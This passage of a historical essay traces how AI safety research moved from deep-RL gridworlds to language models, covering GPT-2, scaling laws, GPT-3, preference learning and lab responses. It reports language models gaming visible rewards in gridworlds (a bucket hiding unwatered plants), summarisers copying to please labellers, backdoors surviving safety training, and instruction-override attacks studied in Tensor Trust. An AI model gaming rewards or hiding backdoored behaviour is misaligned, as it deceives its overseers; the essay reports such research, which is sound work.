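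| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Off-switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In the tomato world, an agent should water plants, but it can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini's visible reward was nearly four times its hidden score, which fits the pattern Leike and colleagues designed the world to reveal. In the absent-supervisor world, a short cut carries a penalty that the agent sees only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they broke the rule but didn't show the change in behaviour that the world was meant to detect.

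The boat race is a less convincing case of reward hacking. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth, and kept going even after noting that it was doing so. But the model that completed proper laps also earned more visible reward, so GPT-5-mini played badly whether judged by laps or by visible reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's good score in the off-switch world was an accident. It mistook the square that could freeze it for an object to collect and walked onto it. After being shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

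Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the models had misunderstood the task. When they told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Unclear instructions therefore explain part of the failure, but the new score was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had achieved without that instruction.

Their training experiments are better evidence that the old problem has returned. They trained smaller language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, which rose while the hidden score stayed flat or fell. Because the models were already fairly competent, they quickly found a strategy that earned visible reward and stopped exploring before they found the safe one. Larger models, different prompts and several changes to the training method didn't fix this. However, the models were much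 smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the test environments were still grids.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* rebuilds five of the gridworlds as tasks for language agents that are closer to real work, including a database migration and a compliance review. The 2017 gridworlds have therefore been useful as designs for new tests, even though the A2C and Rainbow results provide almost no evidence about language models.

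### Does this vindicate the bet?

Opinions of deep-RL safety research have changed with the technology. It looked sensible after AlphaGo, misdirected after GPT-3, and farsighted once language models began to game their rewards. But the quality of a choice made in 2016 doesn't depend on what happened later, so critics shouldn't condemn it because of GPT-3 or praise it because of o1.

Success is better evidence of good judgement when it happens for the reasons given beforehand. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that reward hacking had general causes and would probably become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that reinforcement learning could cover most work done on a computer. Later events support both claims. But the expectation that agents would learn from scratch in games was wrong, and the researchers were lucky that reinforcement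 learning returned as a later stage in training language models, which neither paper predicted.

The early work gave later researchers a vocabulary, a way to test for the problem, and preference learning, but not a solution, as the failure in Pong had already suggested.

On the evidence of 2016, the bet was sound. Trial-and-error learning had produced the most impressive general method of the time, language had shown no comparable progress, and researchers could test their ideas immediately. The amount of work that depended on simulated worlds is harder to defend, because some of the same researchers were producing methods that would work elsewhere. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a year of work on a portable method such as preference learning is worth 5 units if general AI comes from agents trained from scratch by reward, and 4 if it doesn't. A year of work specific to simulated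 agents is worth 6 units in the first case and 1 in the second. If p is the probability of the first case, the expected values are 4 + p and 1 + 5p, which are equal at p = 0.75. With these figures, even a researcher who was 70 percent confident that general AI would come from such agents should have chosen the portable work, which has an expected value of 4.7 units compared with 4.5.

In 2016 nobody could be sure which methods would carry over to other systems, but researchers could have considered the question for each method. It was already obvious that the formula for learning preferences from comparisons could be applied to text and that a penalty for pushing a box into a corner could not. By the end of 2018, after GPT-1 and BERT, it was much harder to justify 75 percent confidence in game-trained agents, and the case for trying preference learning on language was stronger.

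## What GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed, and when

By the end of 2018, GPT-1 and BERT had given safety researchers a reason to try their methods on language. OpenAI made that reason much stronger with GPT-2 in February 2019, a paper on scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Knowing what a careful reader could have concluded on each date helps in judging how quickly anyone responded.

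### GPT-2, February 2019

GPT-1 needed extra training for each language test. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to do without it. They reasoned that the web is full of accidental demonstrations of language tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning, so a model that got good enough at predicting text might learn to do those tasks. They trained four models on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1.

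The researchers gave GPT-2 a task by writing text that the answer would naturally continue. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. For reading comprehension, they gave it a document and a conversation about it, ending with a question and "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on that test, which measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. This matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions, although the best specialised system was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction.

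Many of GPT-2's other results were poor. Its summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article. It answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look up the answer managed 30 to 50 percent. When it did well at reading comprehension, it often seemed to use crude tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. The researchers described its performance without task-specific training as "far from use-able" in practice.

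The more important evidence was the comparison between the four model sizes. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model, and all four would have predicted text better with more training. The researchers had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several systems built to learn translation without paired examples, even though it had not been trained specifically to translate.

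In February 2019, the GPT-2 paper showed that a network trained to predict text learns a range of skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. This made language models a more plausible route to general AI. But the paper's four models were too few to show how far the improvement would continue with size, and a researcher with a promising project in another area had no strong reason to drop it.

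### The scaling laws, January 2020

Eleven months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with size. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so the largest was about as big as GPT-2. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its average error followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

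Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. L is the average error, −log p, per token (a word or part of a word). Doubling N multiplies L by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

Repeated 5 percent improvements add up. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 2.30, which means the model typically assigns a probability of about 10 percent to the correct token. For 175 billion parameters, the size OpenAI chose for GPT-3, the error falls to about 1.60 and the typical probability rises to about 20 percent.

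The error also fell predictably as the researchers added training text or computing power. The design of the network made surprisingly little difference. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the result. A laboratory could apparently get better prediction by buying more hardware, which challenged the view that progress would have to wait for new ideas. The researchers recommended that laboratories with ten times the computing power train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models as large as GPT-3.

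Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend had to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, and they warned that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The trend might therefore break at 100 billion parameters, which is smaller than GPT-3. They also didn't know whether lower error would make models better at useful tasks. Smooth improvement in prediction might hide sudden changes in ability, they argued, just as smooth growth in an economy gives no indication of which technologies lie behind it.

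In January 2020 there was good evidence that larger models would predict text better, but much less evidence about what else they would be able to do.

Some safety researchers knew about this work before it was published. Amodei guided the scaling project throughout, and Christiano, Olah and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, appear in the paper's acknowledgements for discussions and comments on drafts. Steinhardt and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had commented on the GPT-2 paper. A fair measure of how long researchers took to respond would start earlier for these people than for a theorist at MIRI who learned of the results when they came out.

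### GPT-3, May 2020

By early 2020 other laboratories had trained language models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the 17-billion-parameter model and about 117 times as many as GPT-2.

Their main result concerned learning from examples in the prompt. The researchers showed GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved cases of a task, added a new one, and let the model predict what came next. They never adjusted its parameters for the task, so it could use the examples only while reading them. These are some of its scores, in percent except for reading comprehension, which uses the same 100-point scale as before:

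| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| SAT word analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

The most revealing task was the last, in which GPT-3 had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession", a puzzle that rarely appears on the web. It almost always failed with instructions alone but usually succeeded after seeing examples, which suggests that it was learning the task as it read. The researchers left open whether GPT-3 generally learned tasks this way or mostly recognised them from its training.

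At the time of Constantin's survey three years earlier, the best programs only matched the average college applicant's score of 57 percent on the analogies. GPT-3 scored higher without any training on analogies.

Arithmetic showed that an ability could appear quite suddenly as models grew. GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly and 80.2 percent of three-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit additions right and almost always failed on longer ones. GPT-3 had apparently not memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and its mistakes often looked like failures to carry a 1.

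In another experiment, about 80 Americans tried to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by people. They were right 52 percent of the time, and guessing would have given 50 percent. A separate group of about the same size judged articles from a deliberately bad model and was right 86 percent of the time.

GPT-3 still had obvious weaknesses. It could almost never spell a word backwards, it struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 hadn't overtaken specially trained models on some standard language tests.

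Even so, GPT-3's results resolved much of what the scaling paper had left open. The trend continued into the range where its discoverers thought it might break down, and lower error brought new abilities. A model that learns a task from a few examples is also much closer to a general system than one that needs thousands of examples and a separate round of training. This mattered for deep-RL safety as well as for agent foundations. Deep-RL safety researchers already expected general AI to come from trained networks, but GPT-3 was strong evidence that a network could acquire broad knowledge through prediction, before any training by reward.

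### How people read GPT-3 at the time

The most confident early reading came from Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher. *The Scaling Hypothesis* revived an old idea that intelligence requires only simple networks and learning methods, applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. GPT-3 surprised Gwern too. He had thought the results of other large models showed the gains from scale starting to slow, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify scaling further. GPT-3 went well past that size, and the gains continued at about the same rate.

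Gwern also noted that GPT-3 had used only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, and had cost around $5 million to train. He thought models with trillions of parameters could be built for $10 million to $100 million, a small sum for a government or a large company. He expected models like GPT-3 to become components of other systems, including those trained by reward, because they could supply the understanding of the world that those systems lacked.

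He was less accurate about how people would respond. He wrote that the announcement had "sunk almost without a trace" and doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. Within a few years, most leading laboratories were competing to train larger language models. He has revised the essay since 2020, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought that summer than an unrevised post would be. But it suggests that a reader could take GPT-3 very seriously in 2020 without expecting the rest of the field to do so.

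The quiet reception also makes GPT-3 harder to date. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* puts its unveiling in July 2020, but the paper came out in May. Between those dates, OpenAI gave some outsiders access to the model, and more people noticed it once they could try it. May is the better starting date for researchers who followed the literature, and July for people who needed to see the system work.

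In July someone asked on the forum LessWrong whether existing alignment research applied to GPT-3 at all. Alignment researchers talked about an AI's goals, its utility function, its capacity for deception and its attempts to escape confinement, and the questioner could see none of these in a huge model that predicts text. Researchers would first have to show that such a system could be understood in those terms.

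People who answered thought much of the research still applied. One pointed out that a branch of the safety literature now dealt with "prosaic" AI, which extends existing methods, and that GPT-3 more or less fit that description. This person thought it unfair to complain that GPT-3 couldn't plot an escape, because safety research was meant to prepare for more capable systems. The same person argued that even agent foundations had produced a relevant warning. Some of the explanations that Solomonoff induction considers might contain intelligent beings with reasons to manipulate its predictions, so a sufficiently powerful successor to GPT-3 could be dangerous even if it only predicts text.

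Another participant was not convinced. This person understood GPT-3 to produce text that nobody would be surprised to find on the internet, expected larger models simply to get better at that, and didn't find it obvious where a catastrophe would come from. The exchange shows that by the summer of 2020 people were openly asking whether the field was studying the right kind of system, but it doesn't show how many researchers took the question seriously.

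Other sceptics thought there was nothing new to explain. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson recalls people confidently ridiculing him for not seeing that GPT-3 was a "stochastic parrot", a machine that recombines phrases without understanding them. They thought it was no different from ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s. Aaronson says he changed his mind sharply during the pandemic and later joined OpenAI to work on safety. Even in hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. This is his own later account, but he had little reason to invent an earlier mistake.

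By early 2021 the more favourable reading was common among specialists. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a discussion among experts, who found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

### Forecasts before and after

MIRI's staff had not expected machines to become so good with language so early. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a comment that Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote after the release of GPT-4. He said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could, for example, match people at general science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI, but denied that their argument for AI risk had ever depended on machines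 being bad with language.

An exchange from 2010 supports his account. Someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said". If he meant it seriously, he thought a machine that understood English would be close to general intelligence.

In 2020, anyone who held that view had to either keep the link between language and general intelligence and conclude that general AI was almost here, or decide that much of language is easier than it had seemed. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) is an example of roughly the first response, which was a mistake. GPT-3 did well at tasks that specialists had recently considered as hard as general AI itself, so the author took GPT-3 to be most of the way there, and conceded in August 2023 that this had been naive. Bensinger chose the second response. His comment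 is good evidence about his and Yudkowsky's forecasts, but poor evidence about how long they took to change their minds, because it leaves open when they did so.

Even after GPT-3, experienced forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. In mid-2021 Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, predicted AI models' scores on two tests a year ahead. *Language models surprised us* reports the results for one of them, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The best model scored 44 percent in 2021. The forecasters predicted 57 percent by June 2022, and the actual score was 68 percent.

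They did worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted a score of about 13 percent and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50 percent. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score, and he believed he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. By mid-2022, according to *Language models surprised us*, machine-learning researchers seemed to be getting better at forecasting. One contest with two tests can't establish how well the whole field forecast progress, but it makes it harder to argue that any competent person would have seen in May 2020 what was coming.

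### Why nobody should have waited for an alarm

Three years before GPT-3, Yudkowsky argued that no single event would clearly warn people of general AI. MIRI's October 2017 newsletter carried the core of his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought it was hard to guess how many insights were still missing, and that it would be just as hard after the next breakthrough. People could act despite that uncertainty, or wait until it was too late to help much.

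The title refers to an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke about 75 percent of the time, but those sitting among others who did nothing were much less likely to report it. Yudkowsky attributed this to a fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for general AI.

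One reader of the essay was confident in 2017 that general AI would need new theoretical breakthroughs, not just larger versions of existing algorithms. She accepted that she couldn't say how long those breakthroughs would take.

The events of 2019 and 2020 fit Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. GPT-2 wrote fluent nonsense, the scaling paper measured prediction error, and GPT-3 couldn't spell a word backwards, so people could find an excuse to wait in each case. But his argument was about when general AI would arrive. A result can leave that date as uncertain as before and still reveal a lot about how general AI will be built, and the choice between research programmes depends heavily on how it will be built.

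### How far the evidence should have moved a careful reader

The earlier worked example can show the combined effect of these results. In it, q is the probability that general AI will come from large trained networks, and 0.3 is a reasonable starting value for a group in 2013. With that example's payoffs, work on current systems becomes the better choice once q passes about 0.615.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if general AI is coming from large trained networks, divided by its probability otherwise. To update, the group turns q into odds, q / (1 − q), and multiplies them by the ratio. Suppose the ratios are 1.5 for GPT-2, 2 for the scaling laws and 3 for GPT-3. These figures are invented, but their order is defensible. A model like GPT-2 could easily have appeared even if networks later stopped improving. In that case,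 it would be more surprising for the trend to survive a hundredfold increase in size and for the model to start learning new tasks from examples.

- Start: odds 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, so q = 0.30
- After GPT-2: 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, so q = 0.39
- After the scaling laws: 0.64 × 2 = 1.29, so q = 0.56
- After GPT-3: 1.29 × 3 = 3.86, so q = 0.79

The group crosses the threshold only in May 2020, so staying with theory throughout 2019 would not have been a mistake by its own standards. GPT-2 alone would justify switching only if its ratio were above 3.7, which is a lot to claim for a model that answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly. After the scaling laws, any ratio above about 1.25 for GPT-3 is enough. A critic and a defender of the group could therefore disagree widely about how strong the evidence from GPT-3 was and still agree that it should have led the group to switch.

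Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the earlier evidence. A reader who fully believed the scaling laws in January already expected GPT-3 to predict text well, so that part of the result should have changed their views very little. Most of what they learned was what the model could do when given examples. Gwern had expected the curve to bend, so he also learned that the trend had continued.

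### Why people tend to move too little

Psychologists have found that people often respond too weakly to evidence of this kind. In 1966 Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards reported experiments in which people watched someone draw coloured chips from a bag and estimated which of several bags the chips came from. Their estimates moved in the right direction but usually not far enough. Paying them for accuracy reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

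In a typical case Edwards later described, one bag of chips is 70 percent red, another is 70 percent blue, and someone picks a bag at random. They draw a chip twelve times, putting it back each time, and get eight reds and four blues. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red bag between 70 and 80 percent, but the correct answer is about 97 percent. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have.

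People can over-react to new evidence as well as under-react. In 2005 Cade Massey and George Wu published experiments on how people detect regime shifts, which are changes in the process that produces the evidence. Subjects saw a series of red and blue balls drawn from a source that might at some point switch permanently to a different mixture. They knew both mixtures and how likely a switch was, and after each ball they estimated whether the switch had happened. They paid too much attention to the latest colours and too little to how informative a colour was or how often switches occurred. As a result, they under-reacted most when switches were common and the balls were informative, and tended to over-react when switches were rare and the balls were uninformative.

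Massey and Wu's findings may not apply to AI research around 2020, because their subjects knew the true odds and nobody in AI did. The field did resemble the first category, in which under-reaction is the mistake to expect. It had changed direction in 2012 with deep learning and again with AlphaGo, and GPT-3 was a fairly clear signal. But OpenAI had produced and reported all three results itself, and in May 2020 outsiders couldn't test GPT-3. Someone who discounted the evidence for those reasons was not necessarily showing a bias.

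The example can still show what under-reaction would look like. Suppose a second group also starts at 0.3 but multiplies its odds by only the square root of each result's likelihood ratio. It needs two pieces of evidence to move as far as one should have moved it, which is the mild end of Edwards's range. A third group updates perfectly but starts out more sceptical, at 0.1.

| Group | Start | After GPT-2 | After the scaling laws | After GPT-3 |
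|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.3, updates fully | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Starts at 0.3, updates by the square root | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Starts at 0.1, updates fully | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the summer of 2020, neither the slow group nor the sceptical group has a reason, by its own estimate, to leave theory. They look the same to an outsider, since both read about GPT-3 and continued their work. More evidence might not distinguish them. Another result with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the slow group's estimate to 0.65 and the sceptical group's to 0.67, so both would switch at the same time.

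Yet the two groups made different mistakes, if the sceptical group made one at all. The slow group started from a reasonable estimate but updated too little on the evidence. The sceptical group updated by the right amount, so it was wrong only if its starting estimate of 0.1 was unreasonable. Readers can distinguish the two groups only from written probabilities. If each group had recorded its estimate at the start of 2019 and again in June 2020, readers could see that the sceptical group's odds had risen ninefold and the slow group's only threefold.

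## How long each group took to change course

OpenAI's safety researchers published an experiment on GPT-2 seven months after the model appeared. DeepMind's safety researchers published a paper on language systems ten months after GPT-3. MIRI tried a small project on language models about a year after GPT-3, but never made them its main subject. These figures are a reasonable start, but each lag depends on which events mark its beginning and end.

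### Three clocks

The easiest way to date a group's change of course is by its first paper on language models, because anyone can check when it was published. But papers take months to write, so researchers have usually changed direction well before they publish. The date can also be too early, because a few people can write a paper while all their colleagues carry on as before.

Another measure is the time until the group announces a new strategy. An announcement shows that the leadership has committed to a change, but it may come long before or after the work changes. In 2016 MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda but then did very little work on it, so this measure would count a change that hardly happened. In January 2024 it announced priorities it had adopted the previous year.

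The measure closest to what critics care about is the share of a group's staff or money that goes to language models. Few groups publish these figures. MIRI reports that its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, but doesn't break it down by programme. The share can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if a group keeps all its old projects and hires new people to study language models.

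The starting date matters just as much. GPT-2 gave most researchers a reason to pay attention but not to drop a promising project, so GPT-3's release is usually the fairer starting point. OpenAI's safety team is an exception, because some of its members helped build both models.

### OpenAI: from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and six colleagues applied preference learning to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The six included Christiano and Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games. The group argued that people often express complicated values in language, so learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning safe for real tasks.

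The method needed only modest changes. People now picked the best of four continuations that GPT-2 had written for a passage, instead of the better of two video clips. Left to itself, GPT-2 would have drifted into strange text that happened to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries β was 0.1, so a summary that training had made a thousand times more probable lost about 0.69 points. This was a substantial loss, because the researchers had scaled the scores so that the original model's texts typically differed by about 1 point.

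The method worked well with little data for simple changes of style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's "vividly descriptive" continuations to the original's 86 percent of the time. Summarizing was harder, and with 60,000 human labels the model learned mostly to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones by 96 to 4, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better.

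Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. They had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The labellers may also have checked mainly for copied sentences, because that is quick. When the researchers compared four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time but with the labellers only 46 percent of the time. The model learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. This was the same kind of failure as the endless Pong rallies of 2017, so the safety team's earlier experience was useful from the start.

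Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to control. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

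The team gathered more than 64,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about 5 points. They also summarised news articles well without training on news.

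The four months between GPT-3 and this paper are a poor measure of the team's speed, because the paper continued the 2019 work and its 64,000 careful comparisons took more than a summer to collect and analyse. The researchers were working with GPT-3-style models while most outsiders were still deciding what to make of GPT-3. They also had a long-term reason for the work. A summariser that invents facts does little harm and is easy to catch, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

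InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for it to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings for preference learning. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 requests. Most of the requests used across the project came from OpenAI's customers.

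Labellers preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks that required relying only on the text provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced somewhat less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased and still accepted questions with false premises. Training also made it worse at some standard language tests, though the researchers could recover most of the loss by mixing in ordinary text prediction. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and themselves, and not with human values in general.

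"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" traced its method to the earlier work on simulated robots and Atari. The paper came 22 months after GPT-3, but customers had already been using earlier versions of InstructGPT, and their requests supplied much of the data. The gap between GPT-3 and this paper therefore shows how long a mature product took, not how long OpenAI took to respond.

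### Did OpenAI's safety team respond to language models or create them?

Amodei dates his change of mind to before GPT-2. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, he says that between 2014 and 2017 he saw networks improve steadily with size and data in one field after another, beginning with speech recognition. GPT-1 convinced him about language, because a model trained to predict text needed only a little more training to do many other things. Counting from GPT-1, in June 2018, instead of GPT-2 lengthens the lag before the paper by Ziegler and colleagues from seven months to fifteen.

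Amodei also explains why safety researchers wanted larger models. In 2018 he and others at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that the judge could assess answers they couldn't check alone. When researchers tried this, the models couldn't argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. Amodei concluded that thinking of a safety method takes much less work than finding out whether it works on capable systems.

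In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, one founder says that preference learning was "the whole reason" for scaling up language models, since earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Another adds that the scaling research took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, partly because forecasts of AI progress would help persuade people to take safety seriously. A founder who had gathered support for *Concrete Problems* says that its list of problems hasn't held up well, but that getting researchers from several institutions to sign it was important.

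These recollections come from people who now run a company that sells language models, so they have an interest in presenting larger models as a safety measure. A remark from 2019 partly supports them. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* reproduces a journalist's account in which Amodei said he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one good enough for a real conversation about human values. This is good evidence that safety was one of his reasons for scaling at the time, but not that it was his only reason or that OpenAI shared it.

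If the account is roughly right, part of OpenAI's safety team had no lag, because it helped produce the evidence that everyone else had to respond to. That makes the team a poor standard for judging how quickly others responded.

### DeepMind: a paper, then experiments

DeepMind's response began in March 2021, when Kenton and colleagues argued that safety researchers should study systems that act only by producing text. They reported no new experiments. They reasoned that language models had improved quickly, so dangerous abilities might appear in them sooner than expected, and that companies can release a digital product faster than a physical one. They also thought a system confined to text should be easier to control than a robot and better able to explain itself, although it might persuade someone to give it more freedom.

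Kenton and colleagues also found little about language in two 2018 surveys of the field. One took its examples from video games and gridworlds. The other covered designs for safe general AI without concentrating on language, and its lead author, Tom Everitt, was later the second author of the 2021 paper. They did find one important predecessor, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and others, which argued that an "oracle", a very intelligent machine that can only answer questions, would still be dangerous. The idea that text alone could do harm was therefore available nine years earlier, although the oracle paper dealt with a hypothetical superhuman system and gave researchers nothing to test.

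The last author was Geoffrey Irving, who had also been the last author of the GPT-2 experiments at OpenAI. DeepMind's ten-month lag may therefore partly reflect the time an experienced researcher took to change employers and start something new. Leike moved the other way, from working on the gridworlds at DeepMind to jointly leading the team behind InstructGPT. Because a few people carried ideas between the two laboratories, it would be a mistake to treat their responses to GPT-3 as independent.

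Experiments followed about a year later. In February 2022 Ethan Perez, Saffron Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which one language model wrote test questions for a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A separate program flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. That September, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained by preference learning to follow a list of rules. The red-teaming paper came 21 months after GPT-3, about twice as long as DeepMind's discussion paper took. Part of the difference was probably the time needed to build a large model, since DeepMind didn't announce one of this size until December 2021.

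### Berkeley, and people who left MIRI

The lag for Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, depends heavily on who counts as a member. In August 2020, three months after GPT-3, Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues published *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which tested how well language models could predict people's moral judgements. Andrew Critch, a co-author, worked at Russell's centre, but the project was not mainly the centre's. Russell co-wrote *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a study of messages that trick language models into ignoring their instructions. It came out in November 2023, 42 months after GPT-3.

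Neither figure measures the group well. The three-month figure counts a collaboration led from elsewhere, and the 42-month figure leaves out anything the centre's students and staff did without Russell. The centre also had less reason to switch than a group that studied only games, because its best-known theory, in which a machine learns what people want from their behaviour, applies to language models as much as to robots.

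Critch had previously worked at MIRI, where he co-wrote *Logical Induction*. Other MIRI researchers took up language models after leaving. Buck Shlegeris helped found the nonprofit Redwood Research, which in 2021 began trying to stop a language model from continuing stories with descriptions of injuries. Daniel Ziegler, who had led the GPT-2 experiments at OpenAI, was the resulting paper's lead author. Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic and led *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that ordinary safety training failed to remove bad behaviour that researchers had hidden in a language model.

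Measures of MIRI's own work don't capture these changes. If the people most interested in language models leave, their old organisation looks slower even though the field adapts. MIRI contributed slightly to this shift. It helped set up shared offices for Redwood and other groups, and it often suggested that researchers and engineers apply to Redwood if they didn't suit MIRI's own unusual projects.

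### MIRI's Visible Thoughts project

MIRI did try one project designed specifically for language models. In November 2021 it offered up to $1.2 million for a collection of interactive stories annotated with their authors' thoughts (MIRI, 2021). In these stories, a player types an action and a narrator describes what happens next. For example, a student at a magical academy might hear a shout and ask a friend about it. Before writing the friend's reply, the author would note that the friend recognises the voice, that it belongs to a fire mage, and that the friend doesn't know about the zombies outside.

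MIRI wanted to train a language model to write notes like these before each part of the story. People could then read the notes to see where the story was going, and edit them to check whether the story changed accordingly. If it did, the notes would be influencing the text. MIRI also thought it worth funding work on the more ambitious aim of understanding the network's internal workings.

Soares had little hope for safety plans that relied on readable thoughts, but several other researchers' plans did, and he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether modern systems could produce them. They thought this would probably require a model closer to GPT-3 than to GPT-2. So the project was a direct response to language models' new abilities, though neither man had become optimistic about aligning them.

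The public date overstates MIRI's lag. MIRI first tried the project in mid-2021, about a year after GPT-3, but kept it private because it might also have made language models more capable. MIRI made the project public after the private attempt proved too slow and other researchers had published related work.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories that met its standard, and $1 million for a batch of a hundred more. Each story needed about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which would take a skilled author two months. By January 2022 MIRI had accepted part of one story, a few hundred steps long. In March 2023 it withdrew the $20,000 prizes and began paying new authors $10 a step. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the stories, but nobody did so. MIRI added that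 a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful more than two years later.

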